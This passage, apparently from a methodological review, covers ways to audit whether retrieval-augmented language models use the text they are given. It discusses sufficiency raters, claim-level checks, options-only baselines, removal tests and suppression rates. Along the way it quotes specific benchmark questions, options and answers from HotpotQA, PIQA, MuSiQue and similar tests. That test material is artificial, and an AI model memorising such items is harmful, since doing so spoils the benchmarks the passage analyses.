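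If a question is ambiguous, a sufficient text must make clear which meaning is intended and answer the question in that sense. The text may also be ambiguous. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not quite establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

To apply the definition at scale, they gave the question and the supplied text to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. They prompted it to list the smaller questions a reader would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic. It then had to answer each one and give a verdict of 1 or 0 on whether the text was sufficient. They compared its verdicts with human experts' labels for 115 cases, 63 of which were labeled sufficient. The error counts below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

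| Test | Needs the correct answer | Accuracy | Errors in 115 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with instructions and one example | No | 93.0% | 8 |
| Entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 20 |
| String match | Yes | 80.9% | 22 |

Gemini's lead is substantial, but the two-case difference between entailment and string matching could easily be due to chance. The entailment result may also be too high, because Joren and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best for that model on these same cases.

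A rater's accuracy depends heavily on how hard the insufficient cases are. Chen and colleagues tested this on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.993 (0.5 is chance). The score fell to 0.573 when the unanswerable questions were ones people had written about the passage.

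They then gave the same instructions from Joren and colleagues to GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model released in 2026. They paired each sufficient case with a closely related insufficient one, such as the same question with one needed passage swapped for a distractor. A pair scored one if the model labelled both cases correctly, half if it labelled one correctly, and zero if it got both wrong. The average score across six datasets was 0.784. This is equivalent to labelling about 78% of cases correctly, compared with 93% in the original study.

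The newer model is probably not worse at reading. Near misses are harder, and some of the dataset's labels may be wrong, since a passage left in the "insufficient" set could contain the missing fact. On 1,796 MuSiQue pairs in which both sets of passages contained the answer string, the model scored 0.730, while string matching would score exactly 0.5.

Chen and colleagues also built a small scorer called RINSE. It checks whether the text covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when it reads them together. RINSE scored 0.837 across the six datasets and 0.835 on the pairs where both sides contain the answer string. Its worst result was 0.684 on SQuAD 2.0, where GPT-6 Luna scored 0.799. Neither tool is reliable enough for an auditor to trust its label on a single disputed answer.

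### Correct answers from insufficient text

Joren and colleagues report that models answered correctly in 35 to 62% of the cases that the rater had labelled insufficient. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. The range leaves out some weaker results, such as Gemma's 10% on MuSiQue and 7% on FreshQA, and Claude's 33% on FreshQA.

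The table describes eight kinds of case that could explain these correct answers. The last column shows what the supplied text could contribute in each.

| Kind of case | Example | Possible role of the supplied text |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? | None needed, since a guess is right half the time |
| Limited choice | Which of two bands has more members? | None needed, since a guess has a fair chance |
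| Several steps, with fragments in the text | Who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*? The text says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but does not connect the game to the series. | Provides facts that the model has to connect |
| Several steps, with part of the answer in the text | Which role in *Married... with Children* did an actress from *Claudine's Return* play? The text lists the actresses but not that role. | Provides some facts, and memory provides the rest |
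| Too many steps | How many cyclists have won all three women's equivalents of the Grand Tours in one year? | Provides lists that the model has to cross-reference |
| Ambiguous question | Who is the spouse of a cast member from *King of the Mountain*? | Provides several candidates, and the model guesses which one the question means |
| Rater error | None given | May contain the answer after all, or the model's answer may really be wrong |
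| Correct closed-book | None given | None needed |

The text can contribute directly to a correct answer in the two kinds of case with missing facts, in the cycling question, and in the ambiguous question. The cycling text may contain all the needed facts but count as insufficient because a reader would have to combine too many of them. A rater may also mistakenly mark a text as insufficient when it gave the model everything it needed. An auditor who treats every correct answer with insufficient text as an answer from memory would therefore overcount answers from memory.

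Joren and colleagues think the last kind accounts for most of the 35 to 62%, because the models also answered many questions correctly without any text. They don't report how many cases belong to each kind, and the kinds overlap. For example, a model might have learned the answer to a yes-or-no question in training, or an incomplete text might support an answer the model had only partly learned.

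Accuracy with insufficient text was much lower on the 115 hand-labelled questions. GPT-4o was right in 12 of 52 cases, and the other four models tested were right in four or five each. Those questions may have been harder, but their labels are also more trustworthy because they came from people rather than the rater.

A strict rater can inflate the number of correct answers that seem to lack support. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system that keeps searching until it has enough evidence, wrongly accepts 6.44% of insufficient texts and rejects 31.60% of sufficient ones. Suppose it labels 100 texts of each kind, and a model answers correctly 85% of the time with sufficient text and 20% of the time without. The judge would label about 125 texts insufficient, including about 32 sufficient ones. The model's accuracy on those 125 would be about 36%, compared with 20% on the texts that are truly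 insufficient.

Newer experiments also suggest that incomplete text can help. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that give only the broader category of the answer, such as bacterial pneumonia rather than the particular type, with pages that don't mention it at all. The two kinds of page concern different facts, so the comparison adjusts for how well the models did on each closed-book. Three small models declined fewer questions when the page gave the category. Wrong answers rose by 7.7 percentage points and correct answers by 6.1. The margin of error for the rise in correct answers just includes zero, but the result fits the idea that a vague hint sometimes leads a model to the right answer.

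Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that models often answer correctly when the text contains only some of the needed facts. Going by their totals, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 12 of the 13 such questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered seven. At least one model was also right on nine of the 22 questions whose text had none of the needed facts. In most of those cases, the model marked the fact as coming from outside the supplied documents.

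### Wrong answers from sufficient text

In Joren and colleagues' study, the experts judged the text sufficient in 63 cases, but the three larger models still failed to give the correct answer in 14 to 17% of them. Gemini gave nine wrong answers and declined to answer once, while Claude gave two wrong answers and declined seven times. Counting only wrong answers would make Claude seem much better at using the text, although it answered just one more question correctly.

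Joren and colleagues give two main reasons for such failures. Sometimes the source and the answer key disagree, so a model that follows the source is marked wrong. In other cases the model has the necessary facts but combines them badly, especially when the question requires several steps or arithmetic. They found it hard to determine the cause in a substantial number of cases.

Recent models can do much better when the text is short and clear. On the 98 regulatory questions with full evidence, each of the eleven models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 answered between 95 and 98 correctly. These questions came with at most three passages each, and the answers were specific facts such as deadlines and amounts.

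However, the AI agents that labelled the evidence could see the answers from two of the models and whether a judge had marked them correct. The agents also looked more closely at the 16 questions that both models had failed. They attributed 13 of these failures to missing evidence, one to an outdated answer key, two to defective questions and none to the models. If seeing a failure made the agents quicker to call the evidence missing, the set of 98 would contain too few hard cases. No independent expert has checked the labels.

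Models make more errors when the chain of reasoning is longer. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports that 2,758 of 6,000 answers did not exactly match the key. For 1,510 of those, the model had read every paragraph the test marked as necessary. Some of these 1,510 answers were probably correct but worded differently, so the count overstates how often the model had the facts and still failed.

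### Whether sufficiency depends on the model

Chen and colleagues treat sufficiency as a property of the question and the text, regardless of the model. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, define it by how often a particular model answers correctly when given the text, measured over ten sampled answers. Under this definition, the same text can be sufficient for one model but not for another.

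They tested this with MuSiQue questions that require three linked facts, each in its own paragraph. With only the first two paragraphs, the model answered correctly about 6% of the time. With the last paragraph and either of the other two, it answered correctly much more often, even though one link was missing. The last paragraph usually contains the answer, so a model can fill the gap from memory or pick the most likely name or date. In the *Parasite* example, a model that sees Bong's birth year may answer correctly because it already knows who directed the film.

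A medical case shows the same effect more gradually. A newborn has a swollen abdomen, and the diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Alibaba model, was right in two of ten attempts when given only the history, in four when also given an X-ray result, and in all ten when it also received a biopsy report that found no nerve cells. The difference between two and four could be chance, but the biopsy result clearly mattered.

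Li and colleagues' definition is useful for deciding whether a model should answer now or look for more information. It is less useful for auditing supplied knowledge, because it combines the text's contribution with the model's memory. It would count a blank page as sufficient for any question the model can already answer. To learn what the text contained, an auditor needs a label that does not depend on whether the model answers correctly.

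### Checking one claim at a time

The supplied text may support some statements in a long answer but not others, and a single label for the whole answer can hide this difference. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to break the answer and a reference answer into separate claims. It then checks whether each claim follows from the supplied text, and whether the answer and the reference agree.

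They define two measures that bear on where correct claims came from:

- *Context utilisation* = reference claims found in both the supplied text and the model's answer ÷ reference claims found in the supplied text
- *Self-knowledge* = correct claims in the model's answer that are not found in the supplied text ÷ all claims in the model's answer

For example, suppose a reference answer makes five claims and the supplied text contains four of them. The model's answer includes three of those four, adds the fifth, and makes one incorrect claim. Context utilisation is 3/4, or 75%. Only one of the five claims in the model's answer is both correct and missing from the text, so self-knowledge is 1/5, or 20%. The two percentages have different denominators and need not add up to 100%.

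Ru and colleagues tested eight combinations of retrievers and models from 2023 and 2024. Context utilisation ranged from 54.9% to 61.4%, and self-knowledge from 0.8% to 3.4%. For GPT-4, self-knowledge fell from 3.4% to 1.4% with a better retriever. This could mean that the model took more from the text. But self-knowledge would also fall if the model's answers stayed the same, because a better retriever finds text that covers more of what the model already knows.

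Context utilisation measures how many correct claims the text and the answer have in common, not whether the model used the text in the sense defined earlier. A model that ignored the text and produced the same facts from memory would score just as well. Low self-knowledge is equally weak evidence that the model used the text, because the measure leaves out every remembered fact that is also in the text.

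The self-knowledge score can also be too high. Ru and colleagues assume that a correct claim missing from every retrieved chunk must have come from the model itself, but the model might have worked it out by combining chunks, as with the railway publisher. The claim checker can make mistakes too.

*RAGChecker*'s overall score had a correlation of 0.62 with people's preferences between pairs of answers, compared with 0.70 between two human annotators. This supports using the method to judge how correct and complete an answer is. The annotators did not judge where any claim came from, so the comparison cannot validate the method's measures of context utilisation and self-knowledge.

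## Checking which answer the knowledge favours

Checking whether the background knowledge contains the right answer covers only one option, but a model taking a multiple-choice test has to choose among all of them. The knowledge often supports the options unevenly, because many systems search for text separately for each one.

### How a wrong option gets better text

Mitra and colleagues checked which answer the knowledge favoured when they tested BERT. The model scored each option after reading it with the sentences retrieved for that option, and chose the one with the highest score. A wrong option could win because its search had found a sentence that closely matched it, even if the search for the right option had found the needed fact.

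Bian and colleagues did much the same with ConceptNet. XLNet scored each option alongside sentences made from that option's chains of links. An option with many links in ConceptNet could have a lot of text attached, whether or not the links were relevant to the question.

Separate searches can also return identical text. One PIQA question asks what to drink wine out of if you have no wine glass. The options are "a regular mug or glass" and "a regular mug or *wine* glass". Both searches found the same line about pouring a glass of wine, from an article on serving foie gras. Mitra and colleagues counted 33 PIQA questions in which one option contains all the words of the other, and they report that the identical text confused BERT.

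Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, search with the question alone. They criticise two earlier medical studies for giving the retriever the answer options, because people with real medical questions have no options to search with. Leaving the options out also prevents the search from retrieving text because it matches a wrong option, although a search on the question can still find text that favours one.

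### Scoring each option against the text

Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions by Discrimination*, define the kind of evidence that would settle a multiple-choice question. Let s(e, o) be the degree to which a piece of evidence e supports option o. The evidence singles out option i if

s(e, oᵢ) > s(e, oₖ) for every other option k.

Medical text often fails this test because two diseases may share most of their symptoms. A passage about a shared symptom can be true and relevant but support both diagnoses equally.

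An auditor can apply the same idea in three steps.

1. Combine the question with each option to make a statement, as in an entailment check.
2. Take the statements one at a time. Decide whether the text contradicts the statement, has no bearing on it, gives it some support, or gives enough support to accept it. Use the details in the question, but no outside facts.
3. Compare the ratings and record whether the text favours the right option, a wrong one, several or none.

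The auditor should look at the answer key only in the third step. "Several" means that the right option ties with at least one other for the highest rating. If two wrong options tie above the right one, the text favours a wrong answer. Text can also favour an option it never mentions, by contradicting all the others.

The four results can be turned into a score. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) had models judge each of four options separately as true or false, then calculated how often a model with those verdicts would pick the right one. The same rule can be applied to the options the text favours. A question scores 0 if the text favours only wrong options, 1/4 if it favours none, and 1/k if the right option is among k favoured options. The total is the expected score of a reader who relies on the text and guesses among the options it leaves open. Here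 is an invented test of 100 questions.

| The text favours | Questions | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The right option alone | 50 | 50 |
| The right option and one other | 20 | 10 |
| A wrong option | 20 | 0 |
| None | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 62.5 |

Suppose a model gets 85 of these right. A reader who relied on the text would get at most 80 right (50 + 20 + 10), and only if every guess were correct. So at least five of the model's correct answers went against the text, and probably more did.

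### Comparing the favoured option with the answer

The next table leaves out questions for which the text favours several options or none, because there is no clear prediction to compare with the model's answer. For example, Bian and colleagues found 21 errors with support for both answers.

| | The model answers correctly | The model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| The text favours the right option | The model may have read the answer, remembered it or guessed | The model missed the support or overrode it, perhaps because of a false memory |
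| The text favours a wrong option | Something else decided the answer, such as memory, the wording of the question or options, or luck | The model may have followed the text, or would have made the same mistake without it |

Most correct answers from a good retrieval system will be in the top left cell, which is the least informative for an auditor.

A correct answer is much stronger evidence that the model didn't rely on the background text when that text favours a wrong answer. A model that followed the text would have chosen differently, so something else must have decided the answer. That could be memory, but it could also be a guess. With only two options, a model that guesses on 20 such questions will get about ten right, so a few correct answers are weak evidence of memory. The text may also have had some effect, for example by prompting the model to object to it.

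In the top right cell, the text favoured the correct answer but did not determine the model's answer. The bottom right cell is ambiguous in the same way as the top left, because the answer agrees with the text but the model might have given it without reading the text.

Comparing the two rows helps a little. If a model is right 90% of the time when the text favours the right option and 60% when it favours a wrong one, the text probably influenced some answers. But searches tend to go wrong on obscure subjects, which the model is less likely to know about, so part of the gap would exist even if the model ignored the text. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing false passages for questions they choose, but auditors can use only the misleading text that the search happened to return.

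### Adverse knowledge in the 2019 audit

Mitra and colleagues found such cases among the abductive questions, where the model chooses the hypothesis that better links two observations. In 12 of the 100 cases they analysed, the knowledge favoured the wrong hypothesis and the model still answered correctly. In 8, the model was right despite what they call negative knowledge. They don't say whether the two groups overlap, so the total is between 12 and 20.

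One of the 12 is about Dotty, who was very grumpy and felt much better afterwards. The system had to choose whether she ate something bad or called some close friends for a chat. The retrieved story is about Allie, who felt unwell after eating too much, slept it off and woke up feeling much better. The system chose the call to friends.

The story shares "ate", "felt" and "better" with the question, and it links eating with feeling bad. But Allie felt ill because she overate, and sleep made her better. Dotty is already grumpy at the start, so the hypothesis has to explain her recovery, which eating something bad would hardly do. A strict auditor might well decide that the story favours neither hypothesis. The example would then move out of the table, and the correct answer would no longer count as evidence against the text.

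The example of negative knowledge is more convincing. In the first observation, Pablo likes to eat worms, and in the second, he does not enjoy eating them. The wrong hypothesis is that he thought worms were a delicious source of protein, and the right one is that he learned what worms really are. In the retrieved story, Pablo fries his worms in olive oil and regards them as a delicacy. This supports the wrong hypothesis and contradicts the second observation, so a system that followed the story would have answered wrongly. The system probably relied on the question instead, since only one hypothesis explains why Pablo changed his mind.

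Both examples are also limited as evidence because Mitra and colleagues print one story for each question, while their system could retrieve up to ten for each hypothesis. If another retrieved story described someone cheering up after a chat with friends, the text as a whole might have favoured the right answer. An auditor therefore has to score all the text the model received.

### Real support and shared words

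The banana question, described earlier, is one the model got wrong. The retrieved story contains both observations almost word for word and is very probably the source of the question, so a retriever could hardly find a closer match. In the story, Mary's mother makes banana splits for the whole family, while the right hypothesis is about chocolate-covered frozen bananas and the wrong one is about pineapple splits.

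A program that counts shared words could favour either hypothesis, depending on how it counts. If it ignores small words such as "and", the right hypothesis shares three of its ten words with the story ("Mary", "mom" and "bananas"), and the wrong one shares three of its five ("Mary", "made" and "splits"). The number of shared words is the same, but the wrong hypothesis has the higher percentage, 60% against 30%. If the program also treats "make" and "made" as the same word, the right hypothesis has more shared words but still a lower percentage.

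The story's meaning favours the right hypothesis, so an auditor who judges by meaning would put the error in the top right cell, while one who counts shared words would put it in the bottom right. The same doubt applies to all 34 errors of this kind. Mitra and colleagues suspect that the shared words misled the system. This is plausible, but they do not report how often the wrong hypothesis shared more words when the system answered correctly.

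An auditor can test a rating by rewording the option. If changing "pineapple splits" to "a pineapple dessert" removes the support, the rating depended on the word "splits".

Comparing texts by overall similarity, as modern search tools do, is less crude than counting words, but it too can suggest support where there is none. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) searched Wikipedia using only the options of each question. They retrieved five passages and assigned each to the option it most resembled. Choosing the option with the most passages beat chance by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points on four sets of questions whose options were written entirely or mostly by humans. The largest gain was on school science questions, where it got 34% right, compared with 25% by chance.

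That procedure doesn't use the question, so the passages cannot have been chosen because they answer it. The right options tend to be things that Wikipedia covers more. An auditor who measured support by resemblance would therefore slightly overcount the cases where the text favours the right answer. The bias depends on the collection, however. Zotos and colleagues found no consistent effect in a broader one that includes news articles and forum threads.

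### Hiding the question

Researchers use an options-only baseline, which hides both the question and the supplied text, to check whether the wording of the options could have decided an answer. Balepur and colleagues ran this check with four models, including Llama 2, on three tests. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model scored higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer position, in one case by 33 percentage points.

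Later models can also answer multiple-choice questions from the options alone. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on school science, college and graduate questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on the school science questions. Letting the models reason before answering raised the options-only score in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

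One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. It correctly chose the engine, reasoning that the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

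Other correct answers involved more reasoning, as the models often tried to work out the missing question. On the school science test, their guess matched the real question in 83% of the cases they got right and 9% of those they got wrong. This evidence comes from the reasoning the models wrote out, which may not fully describe how they chose their answers.

This distinction greatly changes how many questions count as flawed. *BenchMarker* reports an options-only score of 83% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, but only 6% of the questions count as having a shortcut after it excludes those where the models had inferred the real question. For Social IQA, the share with a shortcut is 23%. The program's verdicts on shortcuts agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

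Training a model to answer from the options alone reveals more cues than prompting it to do so. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in this way. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options for most questions, compared with 23% with prompting alone. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, whose makers had filtered an older test partly to remove such cues. These results measure how far the right options differ from the wrong ones, but they do not establish that an ordinary model relies on the difference when it can see the question.

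In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models answer from the options alone, using 820 questions arranged in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as the sun and the rain, but different right answers. A model that ignored the questions would get exactly one of each pair right. The 12 models ranked in nearly the same order on these pairs as on the original questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. They conclude that the models' rankings were not due to such shortcuts. That seems right, but the order would also stay the same if every model relied on shortcuts to a similar degree, so the result is weaker evidence about how any one model reaches its answers.

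The scores in *BenchMarker* support the same conclusion. Ten models averaged 80% on both the Social IQA questions with shortcuts and the rest. On PIQA, they averaged 86% on the questions with shortcuts and 92% on the rest. If the models had relied heavily on the shortcuts, they would probably have scored higher on the questions that had them, unless those questions are harder in other ways.

A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question or the supplied text when it has them. An auditor therefore cannot measure how much the model relies on knowledge by subtracting the options-only score from the full score, as Balepur and Rudinger also warn. If the model picks the correct option without seeing the question, this shows only that the wording of the options could also have led it to its correct answer on the full question.

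A second baseline shows the model the options and the supplied text but still hides the question. If the model scores well above the options-only baseline, the text favours the right answers regardless of the question. This could happen if each option had its own search and the searches found richer text for the right answers.

Xiao and colleagues ran a version of this test on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with five options. GPT-5 mini had used textbook passages to write a short statement for each option about the conditions that set that option apart from the others. Five open models averaged 41% accuracy when given only these statements, compared with 20% by chance. They averaged 63% when given the patient's case, the question and the options, and 71% when the statements were added.

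The gap between 41% and 71%, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign that the statements do not simply give away the answer, is weaker evidence than it looks. A statement that one drug is the more likely cause if the patient has ringing in the ears doesn't help a reader who knows nothing about the patient, but it may settle the question for a reader who has the case. GPT-5 mini could also use its own memory to fill in what the passages left out, so some of the statements' support for the right option may not come from the textbooks.

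## Taking the knowledge away to see whether the answer changes

Finding out whether an answer depended on the supplied text requires an experiment. In a paired removal test, the model answers each question with and without the text while everything else stays the same. Each question then has one of four outcomes.

| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the text | Kept right | Lost |
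| Wrong without the text | Gained | Wrong both times |

An answer that switches between right and wrong when the text is removed is evidence that the model relied on the text. An answer may also change from one wrong option to another, so it is worth recording the answers as well as whether they were right.

### Gains and losses in the 2019 study

Mitra and colleagues give two of the four counts for PIQA, the test of practical goals. Their best BERT model, which used retrieved how-to text, correctly answered 359 questions that a baseline model without the text got wrong, and missed 166 that the baseline got right. The net gain was 193, but 525 answers changed between right and wrong, nearly a third of them for the worse.

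The paper doesn't specify which questions were counted. If they were the 1,838 validation questions, on which the best model scored 76.8%, the other two counts can be worked out.

| | Right with how-to text | Wrong with how-to text |
|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 1,053 | 166 |
| Wrong without it | 359 | 260 |

On that assumption, about a quarter of the best model's 1,412 correct answers were gains. Those gains can't all be due to the retrieved text, because this wasn't a true removal test. Mitra and colleagues trained the two models separately, and also trained the better one on the how-to articles themselves. Another model with that extra training but no retrieved text scored 74.5%, compared with the 66.3% that the table implies for the baseline, so most of the improvement was possible without giving the model any text to read with the question.

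Comparing the number of lost answers with the number of errors made with the text shows that some counts can't be right. Every lost answer is one of those errors, so a model can't have more losses than errors on the same questions. On a fourth test, about people's parents, grandparents and siblings, Mitra and colleagues report 1,790 losses, but their best BERT model got about 810 of the 9,254 test questions wrong with the text. The 1,790 must come from a different set of questions or a weaker model.

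### Why one run is not enough

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change even if the input doesn't. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured this by giving Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, the same input twice. The two answers were word-for-word identical in only 88.4% of 147 pairs, even though the setting that controls randomness was close to its minimum. In just one pair, one answer was right and the other wrong. Repeating the same input is a useful control for any test that removes background knowledge, because it shows how many correct answers are gained or lost when nothing has been removed.

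A model's answer can vary from one run to the next, so Zhou and colleagues ask the question several times without the supplied item, which might be a passage, a search result or a user's suggestion. Each item in their experiments points to a known answer.

1. Ask the question with the item present. If the model doesn't give the answer that the item points to, the item is *not influential*.
2. If it does, ask four more times without the item and count how many of the four answers match.
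3. If at most one matches, the item is *influential*. If three or four match, it is *not influential*. If exactly two match, the case is *unscored*.

This roughly applies Lewis's definition of dependence for chancy processes. Few cases fall in the middle. For user suggestions, 1% to 6% were unscored, depending on the model and the questions. When Zhou and colleagues simulated drawing the four answers again, 97% to 98% of the labels stayed the same. Among answers that agreed with the item, about 95% did.

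The labels also depend on which answers the automatic judge treats as the same. One question asks what "keep fallin' on my head" in a Burt Bacharach song. The user suggested raindrops, and the model agreed. Without the suggestion, it answered "raindrops" once and "rain" three times. The judge treated "rain" as a different answer, so the suggestion counted as influential, though the model hardly needed it. Annotators questioned the label in 8 of the 100 cases they reviewed. In all 100, a model had misreported what it relied on, so the error rate across all labels may be lower.

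The rule works less well for multiple-choice questions, where a guess can easily match. Suppose a model ignores the text and guesses at random among three options. Its answer will agree with the text one time in three. When it does, there is a 59% chance that at most one of four further guesses also agrees, so the rule would usually label the text influential. For such questions, an auditor should also repeat the run with the text and compare how often the answer appears with and without it. Zhou and colleagues ran this check on some trivia questions, with eight answers in each condition. Influential suggestions raised the share of matching answers by more than 80 percentage points on average, and the others raised it by 7 to 9 points.

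Their results for Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, can be arranged as a removal test. They count the model as right without the suggestion if at least three of its four answers were correct, and as wrong if at most one was. The table covers the 462 trivia questions that this rule could classify.

| | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Kept right | 334 | 277 |
| Gained | 93 | 7 |
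| Lost | 7 | 64 |
| Wrong both times | 28 | 114 |

With correct suggestions, 93 of the model's 427 correct answers (22%) were gains, and all 93 suggestions count as influential. With wrong suggestions, the model lost 64 answers but adopted the suggested answer in only 37 of those cases. The definition of influential is narrow enough to exclude the other 27, where the model failed in some other way, even though it was usually right without the suggestion. An auditor who wants to know whether the text changed the answer in any direction should count most of those 27 as well.

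### How much of the possible improvement the text delivers

A removal test has two conditions. Xia adds two more, to find out whether a small improvement means that the text had little to offer or that the model made poor use of it. The model answers each question under four conditions:

- *No evidence*: it sees only the question.
- *Full context*: it sees a long text that contains the needed passages among many others.
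- *Retrieved evidence*: it sees a few passages that a search has picked out of that long text.
- *Isolated evidence*: it sees only the passages marked as supporting the answer.

Let S_no be the average score with no evidence, S_oracle the score with isolated evidence, and S_c the score in whichever of the other two conditions is under test. The share of the possible improvement that the model recovers is

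(S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no).

A share of 1 means the model performed as well as with the isolated evidence, and 0 means it performed no better than when given nothing. The table shows why all three scores are necessary. Systems A and B are Xia's equal-scoring pair from the first section, with an invented S_oracle added. C and D follow another of Xia's examples, with scores invented to fit it, and E and F are wholly invented.

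| System | S_no | S_c | S_oracle | Gain (S_c − S_no) | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A achieved a much larger share of the possible gain from the evidence than B did. C and D gained the same amount, although D had twice as much room to improve. E and F both score 0.10 lower than they did with isolated evidence, but F's gap is that small mainly because F could already answer most of the questions without the evidence.

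The ratio is invalid if S_oracle is no higher than S_no, because there is no improvement to recover. It is also unstable if the two are close. With scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.52 for S_no, S_c and S_oracle, the ratio is 2.5, mostly because the denominator is tiny. A value above 1 can also be legitimate, since the marked passages may leave out a neighbouring sentence that helps. A negative value means the text made the answers worse.

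Xia calculates the share within groups of similar questions, sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and averages the groups. Replacing negative values with 0 hides harm. For example, shares of −0.5 and 0.5 average to 0 before the change but 0.25 after it. Some groups are also very small. One test divides 200 questions into 134 groups, so a single answer can decide a group's share.

The experiments used five fairly small open models and three tests. One test was synthetic, with made-up facts in long texts. The other two were built from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap with the correct answer.

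| | Synthetic | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Full context | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Retrieved evidence | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Isolated evidence | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Share recovered, full context | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Share recovered, retrieved | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

All five models did better with retrieved evidence than with the full context on the synthetic test, but worse on the other two. On the Wikipedia questions, the simple word-matching search often missed one of the needed passages. Stronger searches that returned 16 passages narrowed the gap and almost closed it for one model on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

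On HotpotQA, the ratio was invalid for 9 or 10 of the 38 groups in each of the three main models. All of these were comparison questions, on which the models scored about 0.70 to 0.78 with no evidence. The recovered share therefore leaves out many of the questions that a model is most likely to get right without the evidence.

The synthetic results need some caution. In a larger run, the share that Qwen2.5-14B recovered from the full context fell from 0.999 with texts of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 0.599 at 8,000, 0.301 at 16,000 and 0.163 at 32,000. In the longest texts, it recovered everything when the evidence was in the last tenth, 0.43 in the tenth before that, and almost nothing anywhere else. Xia interprets this as difficulty finding and using evidence in long inputs. But multiplying each of the last three shares by the text length gives about 5,000 tokens, and two other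 models show nearly the same decline. One would expect this pattern if the software had passed on only about the last 5,000 tokens. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so that may not have happened, but it would still be worth checking what text reached the models before attributing the decline to them.

The recovered share is also a net figure, in which gains and losses cancel, so it describes a condition and not any particular answer.

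### When the text suppresses a known answer

Lost answers are easy to overlook when retrieval helps overall. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, measured them for 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that need between one and four linked facts. Each model answered closed-book, and again with a system that searches up to five times, writing a provisional answer between searches. Their suppression rate is the share of closed-book successes that turn into failures with retrieval:

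suppression rate = lost / (kept right + lost).

The average was 6.7%, with a range from 2.7% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 14.1% (Mistral Large, a model from early 2024). The reported percentages are enough to estimate all four outcomes, shown here for Mistral Large and for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best score with retrieval.

| | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept right | 329 | 459 |
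| Gained | 564 | 581 |
| Lost | 54 | 16 |
| Wrong both times | 239 | 130 |

Both models gained far more from retrieval than they lost, so it was worthwhile here. The losses still matter to anyone adding a search system to a model that already answers familiar questions well.

Astaraki and colleagues suggest three causes: the model may defer to the text it is given, conflicting passages may make it less certain, or an irrelevant early result may send later searches in the wrong direction. Luck is a fourth cause, since some closed-book successes will have been guesses. Measuring how much of the 6.7% is due to the text would require a second closed-book run.

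The two conditions also gave some models very different amounts of room to reason. GPT-4o's closed-book answers averaged nine tokens, while its output with repeated searching averaged 449. In a separate experiment, Astaraki and colleagues gave GPT-4o all the needed paragraphs, and it scored 56.3% when it answered briefly and 78.1% when asked to reason step by step. So part of its rise from 32.3% closed-book to 82.0% with searching may have come from writing more. The text clearly mattered too, since none of the models that reasoned at length closed-book scored above about 45%.

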